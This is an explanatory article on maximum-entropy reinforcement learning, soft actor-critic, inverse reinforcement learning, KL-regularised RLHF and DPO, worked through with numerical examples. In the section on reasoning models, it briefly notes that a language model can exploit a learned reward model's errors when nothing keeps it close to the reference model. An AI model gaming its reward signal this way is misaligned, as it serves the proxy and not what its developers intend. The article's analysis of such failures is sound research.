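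O'Donoghue and colleagues repair the framework with a small change, which they show is equivalent to an existing algorithm called K-learning. The change applies the log-average to uncertainty about the environment and keeps the plain average for ordinary chance. At a temperature of 0.1, action 2 is then worth 0.1 × ln(½e²⁰ + ½e⁻²⁰) = 1.93, and the agent tries it in the first round with probability 0.999. The optimism that was disastrous for a coin toss is useful here because the agent learns an unknown action's reward by trying it, while a coin is just as random on the next toss.

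Defenders of the original framework can reply that the objective is sound and only the description of the problem was incomplete. They can treat the identity of the world as a hidden part of the state, drawn once at the start, and let the policy depend on everything the agent has seen. The transition probabilities are then known again, the KL identity holds, and expected reward over the 20 rounds includes the benefit of learning which world the agent is in. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that this formulation is coherent, but argue that solving it is intractable in all but the simplest settings, so the results depend on the quality of the approximation.

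Gu and colleagues offer one approximation for agents that face a new hidden context in each episode, such as a robot carrying an unknown load. An encoder compresses the agent's recent experience into a short code, and a maximum-entropy policy acts on the state and the code. Gu and colleagues distinguish the information needed to identify the context from the information needed to act well in it, which can be much less. On standard simulated control tasks with changing physical parameters, their method matched or beat the alternatives and used fewer samples. But these agents train on many sampled contexts before the test, which is easier than learning about a single unfamiliar environment where every mistake counts.

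Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) stay closer to the original objection in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*. They ask how likely the optimal policy is to visit each state and action, given the agent's uncertainty about the environment. A policy based on these probabilities explores efficiently, but computing them exactly is intractable. They therefore use a variational approximation that leads to a convex problem, and prove that the resulting policy also explores efficiently. This is still control as inference, but the inference is about the environment and its best policy, whereas Levine's optimality variables are evidence about trajectories in a fixed environment.

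## Learning algorithms built on the soft value function

The soft value recursion visits every state and uses the transition probabilities to average over the possible next states. A robot that sees through a camera has more possible states than anyone could list, and its designers rarely know the transition probabilities. Learning algorithms avoid both problems by training neural networks to estimate soft values from experience.

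### Soft Q-learning

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, introduced soft Q-learning for continuous actions. A network takes a state and an action and outputs an estimate of Q. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γV(s′), where V(s′) = α ln Σₐ′ exp(Q(s′, a′) / α)

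In the toy MDP with a start, a good state and a bad state, V is 1.693 in the good state and 0.693 in the bad one. Without discounting, the target for action 1 at the start is the V of whichever state the agent lands in. Over many tries these targets average 1.493, the exact Q, so the agent can learn Q without using the 0.8 probability of reaching the good state. This works because the recursion takes a plain average over next states. The same update would not converge to the value given by exact inference, which takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

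With continuous actions, the sum in V becomes an integral. Haarnoja and colleagues estimate the integral by drawing actions from a distribution q and averaging exp(Q/α) / q(a′), then take the logarithm. A uniform q works badly when actions have many dimensions. If q is the Boltzmann policy exp(Q/α) / Z, the ratio equals Z for every action, so a single draw gives the integral exactly.

Sampling actions from the Boltzmann policy is hard, so the method trains a second network to turn random noise into actions. Training reduces the reverse KL from the network's output distribution to the Boltzmann policy. The network can represent action distributions with several separate peaks. In simulations with swimming and walking robots, the method improved exploration and helped the robots transfer skills between tasks. But its performance is limited by how closely the second network matches the Boltzmann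 policy.

### Soft actor-critic

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, removed this dependence by estimating the value of the policy the agent actually has. The actor is the policy network, and the critic is a network that estimates the policy's Q. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Act in the environment and store each step (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps. For each one, sample a new action a′ from the current actor in state s′ and move the critic's Q(s, a) towards r + γ[Q̄(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′ | s′)].
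3. In the stored states, adjust the actor to reduce the average of α ln π(a | s) − Q(s, a) over actions that it samples itself.
4. Move Q̄, a slowly changing copy of the critic, a small distance towards the current critic.

This simpler version comes from *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which drops the separate network for V. The slow copy keeps the critic from being trained toward its own latest output. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because an actor trained to choose high-value actions will favour those that a single critic overrates.

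The bracketed term in step 2 averages to the expected Q plus α times the actor's entropy, which is the soft value of the current policy. Since a′ always comes from the current actor, the critic can learn from steps collected with older policies. The algorithm therefore needs far less experience than those that require fresh data for nearly every update.

Step 3 is the single-decision identity with Q in the place of the reward. The quantity it reduces equals

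α KL(π(· | s) ‖ exp(Q(s, ·) / α) / Z(s)) − α ln Z(s)

Z(s) does not depend on the actor, so the algorithm never computes it. The actor usually outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, so the update is a reverse KL projection, a search for the Gaussian closest to the Boltzmann distribution in each state. The algorithm writes each action as a function of the actor's output and random noise, so it can use the slope of Q to decide which way to move the action.

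Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating exact versions of the critic and actor updates converges to the best policy in the permitted class. The proof requires a finite action set, an exact Q and complete minimisation of the KL divergence in every state. Neural network implementations do not fully satisfy any of these conditions, and a Gaussian actor can still settle on the lower of two peaks in Q.

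### A target that moves

In Levine's derivation, the target is P*, a distribution over whole trajectories that depends only on the rewards, the temperature and the environment. The actor instead has a separate target in each state, which changes whenever the critic's estimate of the current policy changes. *Policy Gradient With Serial Markov Chain Reasoning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2022) gives both divergences and describes the per-state one as a local way to optimise the trajectory objective.

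Take the agent that chooses between right, which gives a reward of 2, and left, which leads to three actions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If it starts by choosing uniformly among the three, going left has a soft value of 1 + ln 3 = 2.099 at α = 1, so its target policy for the first decision goes left 52% of the time. Once it learns the Boltzmann policy for the three actions, the soft value of left rises to 2.408 and the target rises to 60%, which matches the fixed share of left in P*.

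The moving target also adapts to the agent's limitations. If the agent must act deterministically after going left, P* stays the same, but the critic's value for left becomes 2, so the actor's target probability of going left falls to 50%. The earlier calculation showed that this is the best policy under the restriction.

In a random environment, the trajectory divergence and the per-state divergence can differ even for the best policy. For the agent that chose between a safe reward and a bad gamble, the trajectory divergence at the optimum is 2.384 nats, while the per-state divergence is zero because its target already uses the environment's true probabilities. But a small per-state divergence does not prove that a policy is good, since an actor can perfectly match an inaccurate critic.

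Cetin and Celiktutan have the agent revise a provisional action repeatedly, with a small Gaussian change each time, so that a simple actor can match a target with several peaks. In a one-dimensional test, the resulting actions closely matched such a target.

### Tuning the temperature

The original soft actor-critic needed a different reward scale for each task. If the rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost uniform. If they were too large, it soon became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions. The later paper replaces the fixed temperature with a constraint: maximise expected reward, subject to an average entropy of at least H̄. The temperature is then the multiplier on this constraint, and each update changes it in proportion to

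H̄ − H(π)

The temperature rises when the policy is less random than required and falls when it is more random.

For the three actions with rewards 2, 1 and 0, suppose the target entropy H̄ is 0.5 nats. At α = 1 the Boltzmann policy has an entropy of 0.832 nats, which is above the target, so α falls. It settles near 0.55, which raises the expected reward from 1.575 to 1.82. If all the rewards were ten times larger, α would settle near 5.5 and the policy would be the same.

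The constraint applies to the average entropy over states, so the agent can be less random where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. Someone still has to choose the target entropy H̄. The theory behind the update assumes a convex problem, which training a neural network isn't, but Haarnoja and colleagues report that the update worked on all their benchmark tasks.

### Entropy now and entropy later

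Boltzmann exploration is an older technique in which an agent learns ordinary Q-values and picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). It randomises the current action, but its values don't include any entropy. Many policy-gradient methods use a one-step bonus, which rewards the entropy of the current action but ignores how that action affects entropy later. The left-or-right example separates these methods from the full objective:

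| Method, at α = 1 | Value of going left | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann exploration | 2 | 0.50 |
| One-step entropy bonus | 1.575 | 0.40 |
| Entropy along the whole trajectory | 2.408 | 0.60 |

Under Boltzmann exploration, the value of going left is the reward from the best action that follows. With the one-step bonus, it is the average reward the agent will earn after going left, which is lower because the agent acts partly at random. Only the full objective also includes the 0.832 nats of entropy that follow. Some recent papers also use "Boltzmann exploration" for policies based on soft Q-values.

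Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, compared the one-step bonus with the full objective on Atari games, using a standard policy-gradient method. The full objective did as well or possibly better, using settings they had tuned for the one-step bonus. They did only three runs per game, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

### When soft Q-learning is a policy gradient

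Q-learning fits values and derives a policy from them, while policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Schulman and colleagues prove that with entropy regularisation the two can make the same update on average. Their proof rewrites Q in terms of its own Boltzmann policy:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α ln π(a | s)

Substituting this into the squared error between Q and its target splits the gradient into two parts. One is α times the entropy-regularised policy gradient, and the other corrects the error in V.

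Suppose the agent with three actions worth 2, 1 and 0 starts with every Q at 0. At α = 1 its policy is uniform and its V is ln 3 = 1.10, but the policy's true score is 2.10. The expected updates to the three Q-values, before multiplying by a learning rate, are:

| | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.333 | 0 | −0.333 |
| Correction to V | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
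| Soft Q-learning | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

The correction raises all three values equally, so here it leaves the policy unchanged.

The equivalence requires the agent to act according to the Boltzmann policy of its current Q-function. It doesn't hold for data from older policies or from an agent that sometimes picks an action at random. The result therefore doesn't cover soft actor-critic, which has a separate actor and a replay buffer. The gradients also match only in expectation, so gradient estimates from individual samples can differ.

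The policy-gradient method must also give the error in V a weight of 1/α. This weight is 100 at the usual α of 0.01, compared with the 0.5 that Schulman and colleagues normally used. They found that such a large weight made both methods unstable, but they still built a Q-learning method whose learning closely matched that of A3C, a well-known policy-gradient algorithm. Their proof covers a KL penalty towards any reference policy.

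### Does the entropy term help?

Haarnoja and colleagues tested soft actor-critic in 2018 on simulated walking and running tasks, with five runs per algorithm. It performed about as well as the other algorithms on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones. DDPG, a popular algorithm with a deterministic actor, made no progress on a four-legged "ant" or on two versions of a humanoid. These results supported soft actor-critic at the time, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy because the algorithms also differ in other ways.

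A closer test removed the entropy term and used a deterministic actor with fixed exploration noise. This made results on the humanoid with 21 action dimensions vary much more between runs. A learned random policy with an entropy bonus therefore trained more reliably, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of learning the amount of noise. After training, the agent generally scored higher if it always took the mean action, so the randomness was more useful for learning than for the final behaviour.

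Schulman and colleagues found another possible explanation for such gains. On Atari games, soft Q-learning with an entropy bonus seemed slightly better than ordinary Q-learning, but soft Q-learning with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy was worse. The two objectives differ only in that the entropy version adds a constant α ln n to the reward at each step, where n is the number of actions. This constant rewards the agent for making episodes last longer, which may account for the improvement.

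Entropy can also make a policy robust. Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then lowers the reward of each action a by d(a), where d can be negative. The only limit is that the average of exp(d(a)/α) over the n actions may not exceed 1. The adversary does the most damage with d(a) = α ln(nπ(a)), which leaves an expected reward of

E_π[r] + αH(π) − α ln n

The policy that maximises reward plus entropy is therefore the one with the best worst case. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at α = 1, the results are:

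| Policy | Expected reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.000 | 0.901 |
| Uniform | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Boltzmann | 1.575 | 1.309 |

The adversary can cut almost 1.10 from the reward for the greedy policy's only action by raising the rewards for the other actions, which that policy never collects. Against the Boltzmann policy, the best it can do is give all three actions a reward of 1.309.

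Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine prove a version for sequences of decisions in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. The limit on the adversary depends on which states the policy visits, so different policies face different sets of disturbances. Their guarantee for changed transition probabilities has stricter conditions. Rewards must be positive, and the agent must train on a modified reward, which takes the logarithm of the original and adds a bonus for unpredictable transitions. The resulting objective is only a lower bound on the worst case. The theorem therefore does not cover every change of environment, or an agent that trains on the ordinary reward and then faces different transition probabilities.

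The best-known practical example is a small four-legged robot that Haarnoja and colleagues trained with soft actor-critic for about two hours on flat ground. Without further training, it walked on a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down steps. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute this to entropy maximisation, but they did not run the same test with a policy trained without it.

The quadrotor experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that the entropy term can hurt when a task leaves little room for error. Sparse rewards pose a different problem, because random actions do not direct the agent's search. In *MAXINFORL*, Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) trained several models to predict the next state and reward, and gave the agent a bonus for actions whose outcomes the models were uncertain about. The actor's target became proportional to exp(Q/α + bonus), and the practical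 version weighted entropy and information separately. The method outperformed soft actor-critic on average across their benchmarks, including on tasks that are hard to explore. Because the main method keeps the entropy term, the results are evidence that entropy alone is insufficient in such tasks, not that it is harmful.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning needs similar approximations, because in a large environment Ziebart's method would require a full run of reinforcement learning after every change to the reward.

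Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, avoids this by sampling from a policy that is only roughly optimal. It weights each trajectory by exp(R(τ)) / q(τ), where q(τ) is the trajectory's probability under that policy, and uses the weighted average in place of the exact one. A few steps of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning then bring the policy closer to the new target.

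In the bridge example, the expected number of bridges per trip under the fitted model is 0.5. Suppose the sampling policy takes the routes with zero, one and two bridges with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. About 60% of the time, a batch of 50 trips includes none on the two-bridge route, and the estimate is then typically around 0.30 instead of 0.5. The original method reduces this risk by also sampling from an approximation of the demonstrations.

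Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine (2018), works with single steps instead of whole trajectories. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the agent's, using the formula

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

Here D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrator, and f is a learned function. The agent's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals f(s, a) − ln π(a | s), so it maximises f plus entropy. If training succeeds, the agent matches the demonstrator, D is 1/2 everywhere and f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. For a demonstrator with the Boltzmann policy over rewards 2, 1 and 0, f is each reward minus 2.408, or −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408.

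Gleave and Toyer show that the classifier's updates match maximum-likelihood updates only if the environment is deterministic and undiscounted, f already equals Q − V for the current reward, and the agent follows the corresponding optimal policy. Training does not guarantee the last two conditions. Guided cost learning also assumes a deterministic environment, because it builds on the 2008 model.

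Even perfect training can't identify the reward completely. Choose any function φ of the state and replace the reward with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

This change is called reward shaping. Substituting it into the soft recursion lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by φ(s), so the policy exp((Q − V)/α) stays the same. Gleave and Toyer also show the converse for a fixed deterministic environment, where two rewards that produce the same soft-optimal policy must differ by a shaping term on every possible transition. Multiplying the reward by a constant, however, changes how random the policy is.

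In the left-or-right example, one could add a reward of 5 for going left and subtract 5 from each of the three later rewards. Every trajectory would keep the same total reward, so the agent would behave the same. But if the learned reward assigns 5 to the action "left" itself, then in a new environment where going left ends the episode, the agent would prefer left to a reward of 2 on the right, although the true reward for going left is 0.

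Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can write f as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) to separate the true reward from shaping. At a global optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant if that reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and a chain of links connects every pair of states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step.

A chessboard on which the agent must move to an adjacent square does not meet this condition, because every move changes the square's colour. With γ = 0.9, lowering the reward of every white square by 1 and raising that of every black square by 0.9 leaves the policy unchanged. The condition would hold if the agent could also stay where it is. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks meet the condition.

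They also warn that benchmark scores can make a learned reward look better than it is. In one common task, the episode ends when a simulated hopping robot falls, so a fixed positive reward at every step can make the robot appear competent. They recommend testing in environments where all episodes have the same length.

In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to industrial control. They added a hidden variable for a plant's operating mode so that one controller could learn from records of several modes, and tested the approach on a stirred-tank reactor and a bioreactor. Such a controller can imitate past operation well even if its learned reward is wrong, but the reward's accuracy matters if engineers want to reuse it after the plant changes.

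## Language models: the reference model becomes part of the target

If every action earns the same reward, a maximum-entropy agent chooses uniformly at random. A language model that did this would write random tokens, so developers penalise language models for moving away from an existing model instead of rewarding randomness. The best-known setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a model trained on a large body of text, fine-tune it on example answers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model it started as, which is called the reference model π_ref.

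### The objective and its target

For a given prompt, the objective is

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a whole response, r(y) is its reward and β is the KL coefficient. As a sum over responses, this is

Σ π(y) [r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) − β ln π(y)]

This is the single-decision objective again, with β as the temperature and r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) as the reward. Its target is the Boltzmann distribution over that reward:

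π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β)

The earlier proof then gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The target is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a normalising constant Z. Each prompt has its own Z and target.

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, and β is 1:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
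|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference × exp(reward) | 0.600 | 0.815 | 0.739 |
| Target | 0.2785 | 0.3785 | 0.3430 |

Here Z is 2.154. The third response has the highest reward, and its probability more than triples, but the second is still slightly more likely because it is three times as likely as the third under the reference model.

The coefficient β works like a temperature, except that as β grows, the target approaches the reference model instead of the uniform distribution. At β = 10, the target is (0.569, 0.315, 0.116). At β = 0.1, the third response has a probability of 0.9999. A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the target, for every β.

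### Two reverse KL divergences

The identity contains two KL divergences, and both are reverse KLs because the trained model comes first in each. They measure different things, as four policies for the same prompt show:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL to reference | Objective | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.268 |
| Uniform | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.759 | 0.008 |
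| Target | 1.064 | 0.297 | 0.768 | 0 |
| Always response 3 | 2.000 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 1.070 |

Training starts at the reference model, where the penalty is zero and the divergence from the target is 0.268 nats. If training succeeds, the penalty rises to 0.297 while the divergence from the target falls to zero. Developers can estimate the penalty during training, because they can compute a response's probability under both models, but they usually can't compute the divergence from the target, which requires the logarithm of Z, a sum over every possible response. A rising KL curve in a training log is therefore the expected result of learning, and doesn't show how close the model is to its target.

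The penalty also splits into two familiar parts:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = βH(π) + β E_π[ln π_ref(y)]

The first part is an entropy bonus with temperature β, and the second is an extra reward of β ln π_ref(y), which is higher for responses that the reference model finds likely. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) writes the RLHF objective in this form. In the example, the extra reward changes the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to −0.511, −0.204 and −0.303. The target in the table is the ordinary Boltzmann distribution over these adjusted rewards. Since a uniform reference leaves only the entropy bonus, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) treats the KL-regularised objective as a generalisation of the maximum-entropy one.

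### One token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time rather than choosing from a list of complete responses. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes an MDP in which the reward is zero until the model ends its response, when it receives the whole score.

If all tokens count equally, the penalty for the whole response is the expected sum of the per-token penalties. Because appending a token is deterministic, a sufficiently flexible model can match the target exactly.

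Suppose responses 2 and 3 begin with the same word, and response 1 begins with another. The reference model chooses the shared word with probability 0.4 and then continues to response 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. After the shared word, the soft value is

ln(0.75e¹ + 0.25e²) = 1.357

The target probability of the shared word is 0.4e¹·³⁵⁷ / (0.6 + 0.4e¹·³⁵⁷) = 0.72, which is the combined target probability of responses 2 and 3. The word itself earns no reward, so the model should choose it more often only because of what can follow it.

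### Tools and users

A model that runs code or talks to a person also receives text that it didn't write. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) treats that text as the environment's response. If the model's code always gives the same output, the environment is still deterministic and the target is still attainable. A person's answer or a live search result is usually unpredictable, so the best attainable score is generally below β ln Z, as in any random environment.

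Xiong and colleagues give the solution, which they trace to work that includes Ziebart's. Let s′ be the conversation after the reply:

Q(s, a) = E[V(s′)], averaged over possible replies

V(s) = β ln E[exp(Q(s, a) / β)], averaged over the reference model's actions

At the last step Q is the final reward. As in Ziebart's 2010 model, the average over replies is a plain one.

Suppose an assistant faces the earlier gamble. It can answer at once for a reward of 1, or ask a question and receive 4 or −10 with equal chance, depending on the reply. If the reference model chooses each option half the time and β is 1, the best policy asks with probability 0.018, the same probability of taking the risk as before.

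Tools also raise the question of what the penalty should limit. The forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* includes the objection that it would be better to limit changes in outcomes than changes in actions. The penalty limits both, because in a fixed environment the KL divergence between distributions of outcomes can't exceed the KL divergence between distributions of trajectories. But the penalty is as large for making a rare, harmless phrase common as for making an equally rare, destructive command common.

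### The case for a Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the KL penalty changes the kind of problem being solved. If a model is trained on reward alone and one response has the highest reward, the best policy always gives that response. They call this distribution collapse, and neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it. They argue that it is the wrong goal for a language model, which should represent a range of possible texts.

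With the KL penalty, the target distribution has the form of a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the likelihood, which weights each response by the evidence that it is good. Training approximates this posterior by variational inference.

The claimed practical advantage is that one can choose the target separately from the method for reaching it. Rejection sampling, for instance, reaches the target without any training. In the three-response example, one draws a response from the reference model and keeps it with probability exp(r − 2), which is 0.135, 0.368 or 1 depending on the response. About 29% of draws are kept, and they follow the target exactly. If these responses are bad, the target must be wrong; if they are good but the trained model's responses are bad, the problem is in the training.

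The evidence for collapse is weaker than the argument for it. Korbak's forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Its outputs ended up with very little variety and mentioned Paris as often as possible. But a single "Paris" already earns the maximum reward, so the reward function doesn't favour repetition or low entropy. The collapse must have come from the training process, not from the optimum.

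Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β, and doesn't explain why expected reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL to the reference model during RLHF. A short calculation suggests a possible reason. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the target's expected reward is σ²/β higher than the reference model's, at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2KL). However, this calculation compares targets at different values of β, while the observation concerns successive stages of one training run.

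### Reaching the target with forward KL

Korbak and colleagues point to generative distributional control, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021, to show that reinforcement learning is not essential. It defines a similar target but minimises the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π). Estimating the gradient requires samples from the target, which can't be sampled directly, so the method draws texts from another model and weights each by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under that model. If the reference model supplies the samples in the three-response example, the weights are exp(r)/Z, or 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43. Training then raises the log-probability of each sample in proportion to its weight, much like supervised learning on a reweighted dataset.

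The target can also encode preferences about a whole distribution. Suppose 10% of the biographies a model writes are about women, but its developers want 50%. The distribution closest to the original that meets this condition multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by nine and keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same. As in Ziebart's 2008 model, the multiplier on the constraint, here ln 9 = 2.20, acts as a reward. Without a KL penalty, a model that maximised this reward would write only about women.

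Korbak and colleagues report that generative distributional control performs comparably to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) extends the approach to models that respond to an input and tests it on translation, summarisation and code generation. He also shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching.

Korbak and colleagues draw a "double dissociation" from this comparison: reward maximisation without a KL target leads to degenerate text, and matching a KL target without reinforcement learning works. They conclude that the KL target explains why RLHF succeeds and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework.

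The second half of the argument is sound. A flexible enough model reaches the same target whichever direction of KL it minimises, so reaching the target doesn't require reinforcement learning. But a mathematical identity can't show that one side of it is the better description, so the conclusion depends on whether plain reward maximisation fails.

### The replies, and what reasoning models added

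Several replies to the forum version dispute this. One commenter argues that a model often should converge to zero entropy, because the best action is not random. They add that if users want ten varied answers, developers should reward variety directly, since closeness to web text is a poor substitute. They value the penalty mainly because it maintains exploration and prevents the model from changing too fast for the reward model to keep up. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that if people can't give reliable feedback on hard questions, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimising a bad signal. Korbak likewise suggests that web text may already contain much of what people value, so that training only has to adjust it.

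This disagreement stems from whether one wants a language model to be a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts, a choice Korbak describes in his replies. He accepts that for a decision-maker, staying close to the original distribution may be only a means to an end.

Later training methods for mathematics and programming fit the first description. They often use a verifiable reward, an automatic check that usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning. With β = 0 the Bayesian target no longer exists, but training still produced useful models. This contradicts the first half of the double dissociation as a general claim. The claim remains plausible for learned reward models, whose errors a language model can exploit if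 nothing keeps it close to the reference model.

Jacob Hilton had anticipated this in the forum discussion. He expected that, with suitable settings, the KL term could be removed altogether, because PPO, the usual training algorithm, already limits how far each update moves the model. Korbak replied that such limits are implicit KL penalties and that training still updates a prior. This defence applies the Bayesian reading loosely, since a limit on each step doesn't determine where training ends.

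A reference model that moves during training makes the difference exact. Suppose developers train to the target, make the result the new reference model, and repeat. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after n rounds the target is

π_ref(y) exp(n r(y) / β) / Z

This is the original target with β divided by n. Ten rounds at β = 1 give the third response a probability of 0.9999, although no single round moves the model far. Xiong and colleagues found that, for mathematics problems, updating the reference model each round gave better results than keeping it fixed on tests similar to the training problems. They note that earlier work found that stronger regularisation helped preserve a model's abilities on other tasks.

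According to Lambert, regularisation is returning as models use tools more, but its purpose is to limit drift from the distribution that generated the training samples. Such a penalty stabilises learning without relying on the original model for information about good answers. The Bayesian reading suits tasks where the reference model contains such information and the reward does not. When a reliable check decides whether an answer is right, as in much of mathematics, reward maximisation adequately describes the goal.

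### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the target also makes it possible to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023. It combines the target with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

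This is the Boltzmann distribution over two options at temperature 1. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) gives the derivation of DPO compactly:

1. Solve the formula for the target for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.
2. Insert this into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and β ln Z cancels in the difference.
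3. Replace π* with the model in training and maximise the probability of the observed preferences.

For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

The term β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] is the model's implicit reward. At the target in the three-response example, the implicit rewards are −0.768, 0.232 and 1.232. Each is the true reward minus ln Z, so the differences between them match the differences between the true rewards. Both sets of rewards therefore give the same probability, σ(2) = 0.88, that people prefer response 3 to response 1.

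DPO fits the comparisons by maximum likelihood, which minimises a forward KL from the observed preferences to the predicted ones. It uses reverse KL only in the formula that connects a reward to its best policy. Ziebart's 2008 model uses the two divergences in the same way, but DPO needs no inner loop to find the policy, because the model it fits is already the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) carry the derivation over to individual tokens. If s is the text before token a and s′ the text after it, the optimal policy satisfies

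β ln[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The implicit reward of a token is therefore the true reward plus a shaping term. Over a whole response, the values in the shaping terms cancel except for the one at the prompt, which is the same for both responses being compared. In one example, a correct summary of a Reddit post was changed so that a job offer of $38,000 became $250,000 and an entry-level position became a management position. The implicit rewards of a model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts singled out the changed words, although the training data only compared whole summaries. This example is promising, but it doesn't show how often the implicit rewards identify errors.

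### Comparisons and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the maximum-entropy version at the token level and shows that, with one choice of regulariser, it is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on good answers therefore implicitly defines a reward, but only up to shaping terms, as with DPO.

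Data on what people write and data on which responses they prefer can support opposite conclusions. Suppose people write three responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If we treat them as maximum-entropy agents, these frequencies imply rewards of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, so response 1 appears to be the best. But people may write it most often because it is easiest to write. If their preferences follow the rewards 0, 1 and 2, they will choose response 3 over response 1 in 88% of direct comparisons. Comparisons can therefore reveal that people value responses they would rarely write. DPO separates the two kinds of information by using the reference model for how common a response is and the comparisons for which response is better.

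### Where the derivation of DPO fails

The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can go wrong when it can't, even with unlimited, perfectly clean preference data. Its example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference model, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ. The responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the first lowers the second.

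Suppose all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and β is 1. DPO fits them perfectly with θ = 1. Reinforcement learning with the same policy and the true rewards moves θ the other way, to about −1:

| | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

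In this example, DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the model worse than it started. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this also happens when such comparisons merely dominate the data. In general, the result depends on how often each pair appears, because a limited model has to compromise between pairs, and frequent pairs have more influence. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables that absorb some of the mismatch, and it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in their language-model tests. A real language model is far more flexible than the example's one-parameter policy, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

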